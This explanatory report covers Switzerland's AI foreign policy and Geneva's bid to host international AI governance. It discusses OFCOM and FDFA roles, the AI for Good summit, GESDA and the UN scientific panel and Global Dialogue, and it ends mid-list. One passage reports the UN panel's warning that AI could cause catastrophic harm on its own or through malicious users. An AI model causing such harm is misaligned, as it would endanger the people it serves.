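# Switzerland's AI foreign policy and Geneva as a hub for international AI governance

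## Who makes Switzerland's AI foreign policy and what its strategies say

Switzerland wants Geneva to be one of the main places where governments discuss and negotiate the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, technical standards and institutions that steer how people build and use it. This ambition predates the current wave of AI and grew out of an earlier plan to make Geneva a centre for internet governance. Swiss AI diplomacy still draws many of its people, part of its legal basis and much of its vocabulary from internet governance. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Switzerland will host the next in a series of government AI summits there in June 2027.

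The Swiss Federal Council's *Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021-24* (2020) describes Switzerland as a highly interconnected country "with limited power-political opportunities" that therefore depends on international law. Switzerland is outside the EU and its exporters sell into markets whose rules others write, so it benefits from common rules. The government hopes to benefit further if the people who write those rules meet in Switzerland.

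### Who decides and who negotiates

Switzerland's government is the Federal Council, made up of seven ministers of equal rank who each run one department and take decisions together. Foreign policy strategies therefore come from the whole Council, not just from the minister who heads the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA). The Council presents a general strategy at the start of each four-year parliamentary term. According to the FDFA's *Foreign Policy Strategy 2024–27* (2026), several departments draft it together, and the parliamentary foreign affairs committees and the cantons, the federation's 26 member states, comment on it. The current strategy has 28 objectives, and the Council reports on them every year. Regional and thematic strategies add detail, and the departments add their own action plans below those.

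The FDFA and the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC) do most of Switzerland's international work on AI. The FDFA runs the embassies and the missions to international organisations. DETEC, headed by Albert Rösti, contains the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), whose officials often represent Switzerland when governments discuss AI. The table combines the responsibilities listed in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* with the international tasks of OFCOM and the FDFA.

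| Body | Department | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| OFCOM | DETEC | Represents Switzerland in many international forums; prepares non-binding measures at home |
| Digital and New Tech Policy Section | FDFA | International digital governance, including AI rules; Geneva as a hub |
| Directorate of International Law | FDFA | Questions of international AI regulation, and their link to Swiss law |
| Federal Office of Justice | Justice and Police | Drafts the Swiss AI bill |
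| Federal Chancellery | Staff office of the Federal Council | Use of AI inside the federal administration |

OFCOM, the federal communications office, leads on much of Switzerland's AI foreign policy, although its ordinary business is telephone networks, radio frequencies, broadcasting and the post. Swiss law allows offices outside the foreign ministry to represent the country abroad. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Organisationsverordnung für das Eidgenössische Departement für Umwelt, Verkehr, Energie und Kommunikation* (1999), which sets DETEC's tasks, the department's offices do so in international organisations as part of their normal work. They must stay within Swiss foreign policy aims and consult the other departments. Since January 2021, Article 64 of the Swiss Confederation's *Telecommunications Act* (1997) has specifically charged OFCOM with representing Swiss interests in international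 forums, "in particular in relation to internet governance".

The article does not mention AI, which OFCOM came to through its earlier work on the internet. In 2003 Geneva hosted the first half of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference on the internet and access to it. Thomas Schneider, an OFCOM official, has coordinated the Swiss follow-up ever since, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Thomas Schneider*. Many of the organisations that dealt with the internet later took up AI, and Switzerland kept sending the same people. Schneider, now an ambassador, leads Swiss delegations at the UN, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe, according to the OECD's *Thomas Schneider*. He also chaired the negotiations on the first binding international treaty on AI, and he spoke for Switzerland as the next host when the AI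 summit met in New Delhi in February 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

Responsibilities overlap more than the table shows. The Chancellery assigns international AI regulation to the FDFA's lawyers, but an OFCOM ambassador leads the delegations that negotiate it. The Federal Council commissioned OFCOM and the FDFA's Europe Division together to prepare an overview of the options for regulating AI at home. A foreign government with a question about Swiss AI policy can therefore approach either the FDFA or OFCOM, and much of the accumulated experience is at OFCOM, the less obvious choice. The overlap is not evidence of a dispute between the two.

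### International Geneva and the host state

"International Geneva" is the Swiss name for the UN offices, international organisations, diplomatic missions and non-governmental organisations in and around the city. Several already shape digital technology. Nicolas Zahn, a project manager at the Swiss Digital Initiative, listed the ITU, the World Trade Organization, the World Intellectual Property Organization, the World Health Organization, the International Organization for Standardization and the UN's computing centre. He added that these bodies matter to digital governance whether or not Switzerland has a strategy for them.

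Switzerland's contribution is to act as host state, which means agreeing with each organisation on its legal status, giving its staff and visiting delegates immunities and visas, protecting the premises and often helping to pay for the buildings. Hosting brings no extra vote in the organisations, but successive governments have treated it as a separate policy field with funding. The Federal Council's present proposals to Parliament for strengthening the role cover 2026 to 2029. Objective 11 on the FDFA's list for 2024–27 is to make International Geneva more competitive, especially in digitalisation, science diplomacy and the environment, and to provide modern infrastructure together with the canton of Geneva.

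The word "competitive" is apt, since existing organisations can leave and new ones can settle elsewhere. Officials have also begun to use the phrase "digital host state". The FDFA uses it to mean both that Geneva attracts talks on digital governance and that its organisations can withstand cyberattacks. The second meaning is closer to the host state's traditional duty to protect their premises.

### The Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–2024

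The first strategy for this field began with a much bolder proposal in Parliament. On 28 September 2017 Claude Béglé, a member of the larger chamber, the National Council, submitted a postulate (a request that obliges the government to examine a question and report back). He asked "how Switzerland could become the global epicentre of international governance" in cyberspace. He proposed a kind of Geneva Convention for the digital world, modelled on the treaties that protect war victims, and a neutral organisation in Geneva to implement it.

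In December 2017 the Federal Council supported the postulate but warned that most of those concerned would be very sceptical of such a convention, and that it would be almost impossible to implement. The National Council adopted the postulate in March 2018 by 113 votes to 78. In its full answer, the strategy of 4 November 2020, the Federal Council still considered a binding agreement on cybersecurity unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because of opposition from Western governments. They hold that existing international law already applies in full to the digital space, and feared that a new treaty would weaken that principle by suggesting that existing law had a gap.

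The strategy has four fields of action: digital governance, prosperity and sustainable development, cybersecurity, and digital self-determination. AI has no field of its own and appears within these four as one technology among several.

Digital governance is the field most relevant to Geneva, and in it the government committed itself to what it calls moderate regulation. Under this approach, Switzerland should apply existing rules wherever it can and support new ones only to fill identified gaps, and rules should govern the conduct of people and companies rather than a particular technology. The field also includes help for developing countries that lack the expertise to take part, and closer contact between scientists and diplomats. To encourage that contact, the government had helped set up the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that looks ahead to scientific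 advances.

The other three fields are broader and touch on AI less. Under prosperity and sustainable development, the government wanted data to flow across borders with few barriers, and it backed the digital trade negotiations that began at the World Trade Organization in 2019. In cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *The Swiss Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–2024*, Switzerland offered to act as a go-between for states in conflict and insisted that the laws of war apply online too. Digital self-determination means that people control their own data and decide who may use it. This field includes transparency in the use of AI, human rights online and a study of a possible Swiss cloud.

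When the Federal Council did address AI directly, it worried about disorder. It saw signs of a technological race and cited a UN count of about 160 ethical policies on AI in countries and organisations. Many bodies had started to write rules without aligning them, so states and companies could pick the forum that suited them best. The Federal Council therefore wanted processes in which as many countries as possible can make a substantial contribution. The diagnosis is fair, but it is also convenient for Switzerland, which can offer Geneva as a single meeting place where almost every government is already represented.

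Switzerland's stated ambitions for Geneva varied between documents. In the strategy, the Federal Council aimed to make the city "a leading centre for debate on digitalisation and technology", to attract institutions of any future system of digital governance, and to strengthen those already there, such as the secretariat of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The FDFA's *Coherent foreign policy in the digital space* (2020), published the same day for a wider public, went further, stating that Geneva "will be the hub for digital governance" and that Switzerland means to become the global centre for it. Hosting debate is a modest and attainable goal, but a global centre of governance implies that decisions are made there, and the same government had just explained why it did not expect a binding treaty. Zahn also saw a gap between the high ambition for a "Digital Geneva" and the political support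 it would need.

### What came after 2024

The FDFA created a Digitalisation Division in 2021 to carry out the strategy. The division coordinated the other departments, held digital and cyber talks with partner states, led an expert group on the strategy and built a network of contacts in Swiss embassies. Its priorities included a Swiss contribution to AI governance and the promotion of Geneva as a hub.

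Soon after the division's strategy ended, the FDFA closed the division. By September 2025 its work had moved to a Digital and New Tech Policy Section, a smaller unit within the Prosperity and Sustainability Division. The department presents this as a gain because digital questions are now handled alongside the other subjects they affect. That may well be right, since AI affects trade, development and human rights. But the work now has a lower rank in the department, and the change came as AI was becoming a higher priority for nearly every foreign ministry. The section's tasks on AI and Geneva are much the same as the division's were.

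Digitalisation also became less prominent in the general foreign policy strategy. For 2020–23 it was one of four thematic priorities, for the first time. For 2024–27 the four are peace and security, prosperity and competitiveness, the environment, and democracy and governance, and digital matters come under the last of these as objective 27. AI itself became more prominent, however. The FDFA's fact sheet on that priority, *Democracy and Governance*, calls an international regulatory framework for AI crucial and promises that Switzerland will play an active part in developing it. In 2020 the government was inclined to avoid new rules, but by 2024 it wanted some, at least for AI.

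No separate digital foreign policy strategy seems to have replaced the first. The FDFA's *Thematic strategies* listed three in mid-2026, on consular services, international cooperation and communication abroad, and none on digital policy. Objective 27 and three measures in the National Cyberstrategy guide the new section. On cyberspace, the general strategy for 2024–27 refers back to the old digital strategy, which was entering its last year when the Swiss government (2024) adopted the general one. The similarly named Digital Switzerland Strategy steers digital policy at home, although global responsibility is one of the themes of its 2026 edition. So the most detailed public account of what Switzerland wants from digital diplomacy dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

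### The Council of Europe convention and the rules at home

Switzerland's recommendations abroad depend a good deal on its choices at home. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided against a general AI law like the EU's, as its *AI regulation* (2025) set out. It chose instead to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and otherwise to regulate by sector, in fields such as healthcare and transport. Only matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection, will get rules that apply to all sectors. Schneider chaired the negotiation of the convention, which states outside Europe may also join. The convention leaves governments a lot of room, since it contains no specific prohibitions and only requires each state to assess whether it needs further rules, as the Zurich law firm Homburger notes in *Swiss AI Regulation*.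 That helps to explain why a government so wary of new digital treaties could champion this one, which mostly applies existing rights to a new technology. *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with Schneider for the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), presents the Swiss approach as a middle way that the country wants to show the world in 2027.

Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025 but had not ratified it by late 2026. The Federal Council originally asked for a draft law to be ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on 28 October 2026, gives spring 2027 as the new date. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The plan's voluntary measures are further along. OFCOM has published a survey of what federal agencies are doing about AI in their sectors and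 a guide that helps companies and associations write their own codes of conduct.

The delay is short, but it means Switzerland will almost certainly host the June 2027 summit as a signatory of the convention and not yet a party to it. A Swiss consultation normally lasts at least three months. The government must then evaluate the replies and send a bill to Parliament, where both chambers have to approve it. This timing is awkward because Schneider urged other countries to put the convention into practice at a UN forum in 2026, as reported in the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026).

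The government also cannot take Parliament's consent for granted. In its yearly foreign policy report, the *Aussenpolitischer Bericht 2025*, the Federal Council conceded that support for multilateral processes is falling in Switzerland too, and pointed to the UN migration pact. Switzerland and Mexico had guided the negotiations on the pact, and Switzerland had written its own interests into the text. The pact was not legally binding, but many members of Parliament feared that it would bind the country in practice, and in 2024 Parliament refused to let Switzerland join.

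## The government's case for Geneva and the institutions behind it

The government made its most candid case for Geneva in an internal discussion paper that became public under the freedom of information law. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (the German abbreviations for DETEC and the FDFA) asked the Federal Council in June 2025 to decide whether Switzerland should host an AI summit. Much of the paper repeats what ministers say in speeches, but it also gives a frank account of the pressure on Geneva. Rösti's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026), the minister's opening address to the ITU's AI summit a year later, contains no such account.

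### The arguments for Geneva

The departments wrote that leading states increasingly see AI as a race, and that measures such as American export controls on chips threaten to deepen the divisions between large powers. They argued that Switzerland could act as a bridge-builder, and that hosting a global summit would show the benefits of cooperation and common rules and help create international AI governance that works. They added that this would also serve Swiss economic interests.

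In practice, bridge-building mostly means giving others a place and a procedure for discussing their disagreements. Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the FDFA, said in the FDFA's *Digital International Geneva* (2026) that bridge-building is "not about telling others what is right or wrong" but about defining shared values and acting on them. His example was the Geneva Dialogue, a Swiss initiative in which companies and other non-state actors discuss their responsibilities in cyberspace. The Dialogue led to the Geneva Manual, which serves as a basis for further talks between states.

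The role has drawbacks. In *Realitycheck der Ambitionen der Schweizer Digitalaussenpolitik*, a discussion paper for the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus, Kohler, Pangrazzi and Zahn (2022) noted that Switzerland holds back in some forums and is reluctant to publicly blame states for cyberattacks. They thought this was probably because strong advocacy of Western values could damage Geneva's standing as an impartial platform. A small country is also exposed to pressure from the powers it wants to bring together. According to foraus' *Break the silos, Bridge the gap*, the Federal Council postponed draft rules for online platforms in April 2025, most likely for fear of antagonising the United States during trade talks. If so, it is easier for Switzerland to host talks between large powers than to take a position that one of them dislikes.

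The argument from numbers is more solid. According to a student research report for the Geneva Graduate Institute (2025), the city has 43 international organisations, 184 permanent missions and 750 non-governmental organisations, and hosts about 5,000 meetings a year with more than 500,000 delegates. For poorer countries the missions matter most, because a government that already has diplomats in Geneva can join a new negotiation there without opening another office. Rösti also argued that this concentration helps ideas move faster from the laboratory into use, but he gave no example, and the claim is harder to check. Having many organisations in one city also does not give any of them authority over AI.

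The departments also pointed to Switzerland's record, writing that it has had a reputation as a constructive partner in digital policy since it hosted the World Summit on the Information Society in 2003. That summit's Geneva Declaration of Principles helped establish the multistakeholder model for the internet, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. The people and practices of that process carry over to AI, as OFCOM's role shows.

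The weakest part of the case is its appeal to humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects people in war. Switzerland is the depositary of the Geneva Conventions, which means it keeps the original treaties and records which states have joined. The departments concluded that Geneva offers a unique setting for a responsible discussion of AI. The problems they then listed were unequal access to computing power and data, discriminatory results, opaque decisions and the misuse of sensitive data. Humanitarian law has little bearing on any of these in peacetime, so Geneva's humanitarian tradition mainly offers a civilian AI summit a good reputation. The law would be much more relevant to military AI, which the departments did not mention there.

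### The pressure on Geneva

In the same paper, the departments told the Federal Council that Geneva was under pressure from several sides. UN headquarters was trying to move important parts of the organisation's digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York. Other countries, especially in the Gulf but also in Europe, were courting international organisations to gain influence over digital governance. The new US administration's policy was also causing international offices to shrink, in Geneva and elsewhere. The departments expected the need for cooperation on digital policy to grow regardless of geopolitics, so they saw it as a field in which Geneva could still strengthen its position.

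Earlier cases support the point about competitors. The UN International Computing Centre, which provides IT services to UN agencies, has had its headquarters in Geneva since 1971. In 2012 it opened an office in Valencia, now by far its largest, because Spain was willing to help pay for it, according to Kohler and Zahn's *Closing the Digital Geneva Gap*. The International Committee of the Red Cross put its "delegation for cyberspace" in Luxembourg. The main attraction there seems to have been the offer of "data embassies", sections of a data centre that are exempt from local jurisdiction. The World Health Organization opened a hub for pandemic intelligence in Berlin, and UNESCO an AI research centre in Ljubljana. None of these organisations moved its headquarters, but all except UNESCO are based in Geneva and put new work in another country, a loss that a host state can overlook more easily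 than a departure.

The Federal Council has responded with financial support for International Geneva. Swissinfo reported that the measures included an extra CHF 21.5 million for 2025, a request for CHF 130.4 million for 2026 to 2029, and an interest-free CHF 78 million loan over 50 years to the foundation that manages buildings for international organisations. The Council also suspended loan repayments for some organisations. In its request to Parliament, it listed the governance of new technologies as one of four fields of action, alongside the reception of organisations, their infrastructure and partnerships. AI diplomacy is thus partly a plan to sustain International Geneva, which helps to explain why officials so often measure success by whether an event or an office comes to Geneva.

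### AI for Good

The ITU's AI for Good summit is the largest AI event in Geneva and the one ministers mention most readily. The ITU, which has 194 member states and sets technical standards for telecommunications, has run the summit since 2017. According to the ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026), more than 50 UN partners contribute, and Switzerland is "co-convener".

Companies and foreign governments help pay for it. The top-tier sponsors in 2026 were Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. A South Korean and a Japanese ministry came next, followed by the consultancy EY and the publisher Wiley. Google, Lenovo and TikTok were "networking partners". The ITU's list ranks the sponsors but gives no amounts, so it does not show the size of the Swiss share. The ITU also introduced a participation fee that year, though member states,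 UN agencies, civil society organisations and people under 18 still got in free. Such sponsorship is normal for a trade fair but more awkward for a forum on rules, because some of the sponsors sell the products the rules would cover.

Much of AI for Good resembles a trade fair. Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026) showed a dancing robot from the Chinese company AgiBot, a robot dog from China Mobile, a Swiss robot performing martial arts and an art installation that turns brain activity into patterns. The programme also had start-up competitions, training sessions, a film festival and a robotics contest for young people. AI for Good's stated purpose is to show and help spread uses of AI in fields such as health, education and disaster response, particularly in developing countries.

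The AI for Good summit also hosts less visible work on standards. The 2026 sessions covered the testing of AI systems, deepfakes and the security of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The summit also produced a new focus group on such agents, which will develop ways to establish an agent's digital identity and keep its behaviour accountable, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). An ITU focus group cannot adopt a standard itself. It prepares material for the study groups, where members negotiate and approve standards. This slow process is the closest AI for Good comes to making rules, and the standards remain voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

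The ITU added a day of political talks, the AI Governance Dialogue, on 10 July 2025, which brought ministers and senior officials together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It was separate from the UN's Global Dialogue, which took place next to AI for Good a year later. The two co-chairs, Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the telecommunications regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, produced a ten-point summary. Their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) called for transparency, technical standards, help for countries with little expertise, some governance of computing power and large models, and practical action instead of more declarations. Nearly every sentence describes what governance "should" do, without setting a deadline or naming a responsible body. The co-chairs described the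 text as their own vision, and it does not commit any government to anything.

The summit is growing, although the published figures make it hard to tell how fast. The ITU (2025) reported over 11,000 participants from 169 countries in 2025, and its figures for 2026 were over 12,000 from 177 countries. Both totals include the yearly follow-up to the 2003 information society summit, a separate UN event held the same week. In their 2025 paper, DETEC and the FDFA put AI for Good alone at more than 5,000. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) reported a new visitor record for 2026, even though the ITU began to charge that year. The range of countries represented may matter more than the total. Ministers from 100 countries came to the 2025 events, more than half of them from developing countries. By contrast, the departments observed that few representatives of the global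 South other than India had attended the government AI summits up to Paris.

As co-host, Switzerland gets a minister on the opening stage, space for Swiss exhibits and a regular audience. The Swiss government's *Federal Councillor Albert Rösti to open AI for Good Global Summit* (2026) describes the event as a showcase for International Geneva. Co-hosting does not give Switzerland control of the ITU's agenda. The summit can start standards work and bring subjects to ministers' attention, but it cannot adopt a treaty, bind a company or inspect an AI system.

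### The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator

While AI for Good displays existing technology, GESDA tells diplomats about science that may arrive in 5, 10 or 25 years, so that they have time to prepare. The Federal Council and the canton of Geneva founded it in 2019 with the city's support. In March 2022, after a three-year pilot, the government extended the foundation's life to 2032 and promised it CHF 3 million a year for ten years from 2023 (Swiss Federal Council, *Diplomatie scientifique*, 2022). This covers barely a third of the planned basic costs, which must therefore be a little over CHF 9 million a year, and GESDA has to find the rest elsewhere.

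Digital Watch's *Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator* describes GESDA as an independent foundation, but the government retains considerable control over it. Under the FDFA's *Fonctionnement de la Fondation «Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator»*, the department appoints the Confederation's representative, can instruct that person, and approves projects. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, chairs the foundation.

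GESDA's main product is the Science Breakthrough Radar, a yearly survey of research. According to GESDA, the work begins with online workshops of two to four hours. An academic chairs each one, and leading researchers in four parts of a field say what breakthroughs they expect, what stands in the way and when those obstacles might be overcome. They do not have to agree, and GESDA records conflicting views. Its writers turn the discussion into a brief, which the participants correct and the chair approves. Scholars from the social sciences and humanities then discuss in separate sessions what these breakthroughs could mean for people and societies. GESDA's *A Letter from the Chairmen* credits 2,500 scientists in 40 areas of research for the fifth edition. The first, in 2021, had just over 500 contributors.

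GESDA also surveys researchers around the world to give each topic a score, called Anticipation Potential. It averages the answers in stages, and the result comes to:

Anticipation Potential = (R + W + T + O) / 4

Here R is the expected effect on research and W the effect on people, societies and the planet. T is the time until major advances arrive, and O is how open the field still is in its directions, theories and methods. A longer wait raises the score. GESDA chose this deliberately, because it wants to measure how much room there is to shape a technology rather than its urgency. The choice is reasonable for a foundation that looks 25 years ahead, but it fits AI poorly. If two technologies are otherwise alike, the one that arrives next year scores lower than the one that arrives in 2045, so diplomats cannot use the Radar to decide what to deal with first.

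To turn forecasts into diplomatic projects, GESDA presents the Radar to diplomats, companies and scientists at its summit in Geneva each October. If a topic seems promising, it brings together a task force from these groups to work out a practical proposal. Scientific experts advise on the design, and the FDFA must approve the project. The Open Quantum Institute is the model for this process. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles and could eventually solve some problems that ordinary machines cannot. They were on the Radar early, and by 2022 GESDA was running a competition in the field. The institute, hosted by CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, began working on applying quantum algorithms to the UN's development goals before the technology had matured. GESDA's *The Anticipation Summit* also credits the Radar with supporting a resolution on neurotechnology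 at the UN Human Rights Council and work on the biosecurity risks of synthetic biology.

None of these examples is about AI, on which GESDA has mostly produced analysis and discussion. Its Radar puts advanced AI in the same theme as quantum computing, and for the 2024 edition GESDA worked with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Columbia University on what AI means for peace and war. GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* again treats AI as a field of strategic rivalry and adds a study of how geopolitics affects research. The topics GESDA announced for its October 2026 summit included what rules the world can still agree on as machines gain real power over people's lives. According to Digital Watch, GESDA planned to launch more initiatives like the quantum institute from July 2026, in areas such as neuro-augmentation, "eco-augmentation", space, synthetic biology and the future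 of peace and war, but AI was not among the examples. There may be a good reason for this, since many organisations already work on AI and GESDA adds most where few others are looking. But it means that GESDA, the Swiss institution built to anticipate technology, has had little visible part in diplomacy on AI, the technology that matters most to foreign ministries today.

An independent panel under Stephen Toope, president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, reviewed GESDA's Radar from July 2025 to February 2026 and issued recommendations on its future. GESDA lists five subjects for the review: the choice of topics, the method, flexibility, format and engagement with researchers. None of these is specifically about whether diplomats use the Radar or whether anything changes when they do, although that is what the Swiss government pays for. Years earlier, Kohler and Zahn had praised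 GESDA's foresight but found it unclear how its results enter governance processes.

### The foraus critique and what has changed since

The foraus papers remain the most thorough outside examination of the Swiss plan. Kohler and colleagues welcomed the ambition to make Geneva the capital of digital governance and said it would require skilled staff, coordination between departments, credibility with the major powers and the political will to back specific projects. They found gaps in all four, the largest in political will.

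Their example of the need for coordination was a large company proposing a new internet protocol in a technical forum. OFCOM is responsible for the protocol, but the FDFA is responsible for any geopolitical consequences. Committees of the Federal Council can include only three of the seven departments, and in 2022 neither of the two committees on digital matters included the FDFA or DETEC. They proposed a new committee with both departments, or a wider body like the one that coordinates policy on China, where every department has a seat.

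The paper also explained why it is hard for Geneva to gain more authority. Switzerland could try to expand the mandates of organisations already there, attract existing ones or help to found new ones. China and Russia have long wanted to extend the ITU's mandate to the internet and to technologies such as AI, which would bring real decisions to Geneva. The United States and other Western governments are very sceptical, because the ITU is an organisation of states and they prefer the multistakeholder model. Switzerland also supports that model, so it does not back the proposals that would strengthen Geneva most. Attracting existing bodies was not realistic either, since most of the relevant UN organisations were already in Geneva and the main internet bodies showed no wish to leave the American west coast. The remaining option was to help found new institutions for new technologies. The paper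 recommended an international scientific panel on AI, which two of its authors had proposed in 2019 and which the UN took up in its own form in 2025.

Some of this has changed. The FDFA is setting up a cybersecurity centre for international organisations and NGOs in Geneva, and has started a programme to promote AI projects in the city's organisations. Both offer practical services in response to competition from places like Valencia and Luxembourg. Political will has also grown. Switzerland campaigned against rival candidates to host the 2027 summit, although the Federal Council insisted that the summit should need no additional federal funds.

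Coordination has improved mainly for the summit. OFCOM leads the project and shares responsibility for the individual strands of work with FDFA staff. In October 2025 the two held a briefing for all interested federal offices. This arrangement is close to what the foraus paper called for, but it is a project team with an end date. The FDFA's permanent structure is weaker than when the paper was written, because its digitalisation division no longer exists.

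In its later post, foraus criticized a different weakness, the gap between Geneva's experts and the people who enforce technology law. It argued that UN agencies work too separately from one another, and that the specialists who attend their meetings often have no power over the companies concerned. At the World Health Assembly, for instance, health officials discuss how online platforms affect teenagers, but the regulators who could act are mostly absent. The think tank wants Switzerland to invite those regulators to Geneva, beginning with the 2027 summit, and to adopt its own rules for online platforms.

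## The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue, and how much Geneva gains from them

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, an idea the foraus paper had also recommended, and a yearly forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva, but governments negotiated both bodies in New York and will make most of the decisions about them there.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

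Both bodies began as recommendations from an advisory group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Member states took up both in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on common aims for digital technology annexed to the Pact for the Future. They left the details for later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led.

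The panel's tasks narrowed during those talks. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of the first consultations, described a panel that would give early warnings and start its own research on gaps in countries' expertise. Under the first full draft, of March 2025, the secretary-general would have chosen 20 experts to control the reports, and the General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to contribute to them, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The final text provides for a single panel of 40 people who synthesise and analyse existing research.

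The UN General Assembly adopted that text, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025 without a vote, as no government, including the United States, insisted on one. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the rules for the panel, whose members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, which an earlier draft had only encouraged them to do. The panel writes one report a year, plus shorter briefs if it wishes. These must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments how strong the evidence for a risk is but cannot tell them which law to pass.

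The Dialogue lasts at most two days and is held alongside an existing UN conference. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments and other participants discuss cooperation and exchange experience, but they cannot adopt binding rules. In July 2025, the fourth revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), still called for governments to negotiate a declaration on their shared priorities. The resolution adopted six weeks later only asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations and "agree on common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Compact.

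Neither body may deal with military AI, the field in which Geneva's humanitarian tradition would count most.

### What Switzerland asked for and where the functions went

Switzerland's public statements around the time of the talks were general. The most direct is *Déclaration de la Suisse* (Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations, 2025), which a Swiss diplomat delivered to the UN Economic and Social Council in New York on 6 May. Switzerland said it firmly believed in multistakeholder processes and in Geneva's central place in shaping an inclusive digital future. It cited a Swiss example, ICAIN, a network that provides computing power, data and expertise for development projects. The statement does not mention the panel's independence or the seat of the secretariat, so it does not show whether Swiss negotiators pressed for either.

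Switzerland's position on access for non-governmental groups is clearer. In an earlier address to the Security Council, the Swiss government called the inclusion of state and non-state participants essential and described the UN as a place to keep different countries' rules compatible. In New Delhi in 2026, Schneider said Switzerland would try to build on forums that already work, including the Internet Governance Forum and AI for Good, instead of duplicating them. Both already have a base in Geneva, so this sensible principle also favours Switzerland.

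Successive drafts became more favourable to Geneva on where the Dialogue would meet. Under the March text, the Dialogue would have opened in New York in September 2025 and come to Geneva a year later. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), scheduled the 2026 meeting alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva and the 2027 meeting in New York, with no plan for later years. By 17 July the text had the Dialogue alternate between the two cities. Three weeks earlier, UVEK and EDA had warned the Federal Council that UN headquarters was trying to draw AI governance to New York. The drafts do not record who asked for the alternation, so the timing does not prove that Switzerland obtained it.

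The resolution does not set a location for the secretariat or provide new money for it. The secretary-general's executive office, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO share the work, according to the United Nations (2026). Only the ITU is in Geneva. The March draft did not list the secretary-general's office. Its addition is consistent with the departments' description of UN headquarters as wanting to keep the subject close to itself.

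| Function | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| Appointing the panel | General Assembly, New York |
| Hearing the panel's updates, up to twice a year | General Assembly, New York |
| Dialogue and presentation of the panel's report | Geneva in 2026, New York in May 2027, then alternating |
| Secretariat | Shared between New York, Geneva and Paris |
| Consultations on common understandings | Co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue, which meets in New York |
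| Review of both bodies | General Assembly, New York, in the session that opens in September 2027 |

New York also hosted the Dialogue's launch by the General Assembly's president on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The panel's co-chairs briefed governments there on 19 June 2026, before anyone in Geneva had seen a report.

### The first Dialogue, July 2026

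Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the first Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", the ITU reported. He was alluding to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July at Geneva's Palexpo centre. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants just after the meeting, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200.

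The preparations drew wider participation than the meeting. Over six months, governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), a critique from the research group Digital Futures Lab, reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group.

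The first day focused on the scientific panel. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa lead it. The panel had released its preliminary report on 1 July (China Daily, 2026), which left delegations less than a week to read it. The panel warned that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (quoted in UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*) and that it could cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. The panel also doubted that existing liability law is adequate to hold multinational companies responsible for harm from their AI products.

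What the co-chairs drew from the two days was much milder. They saw four areas of emerging convergence, set out in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gain access.
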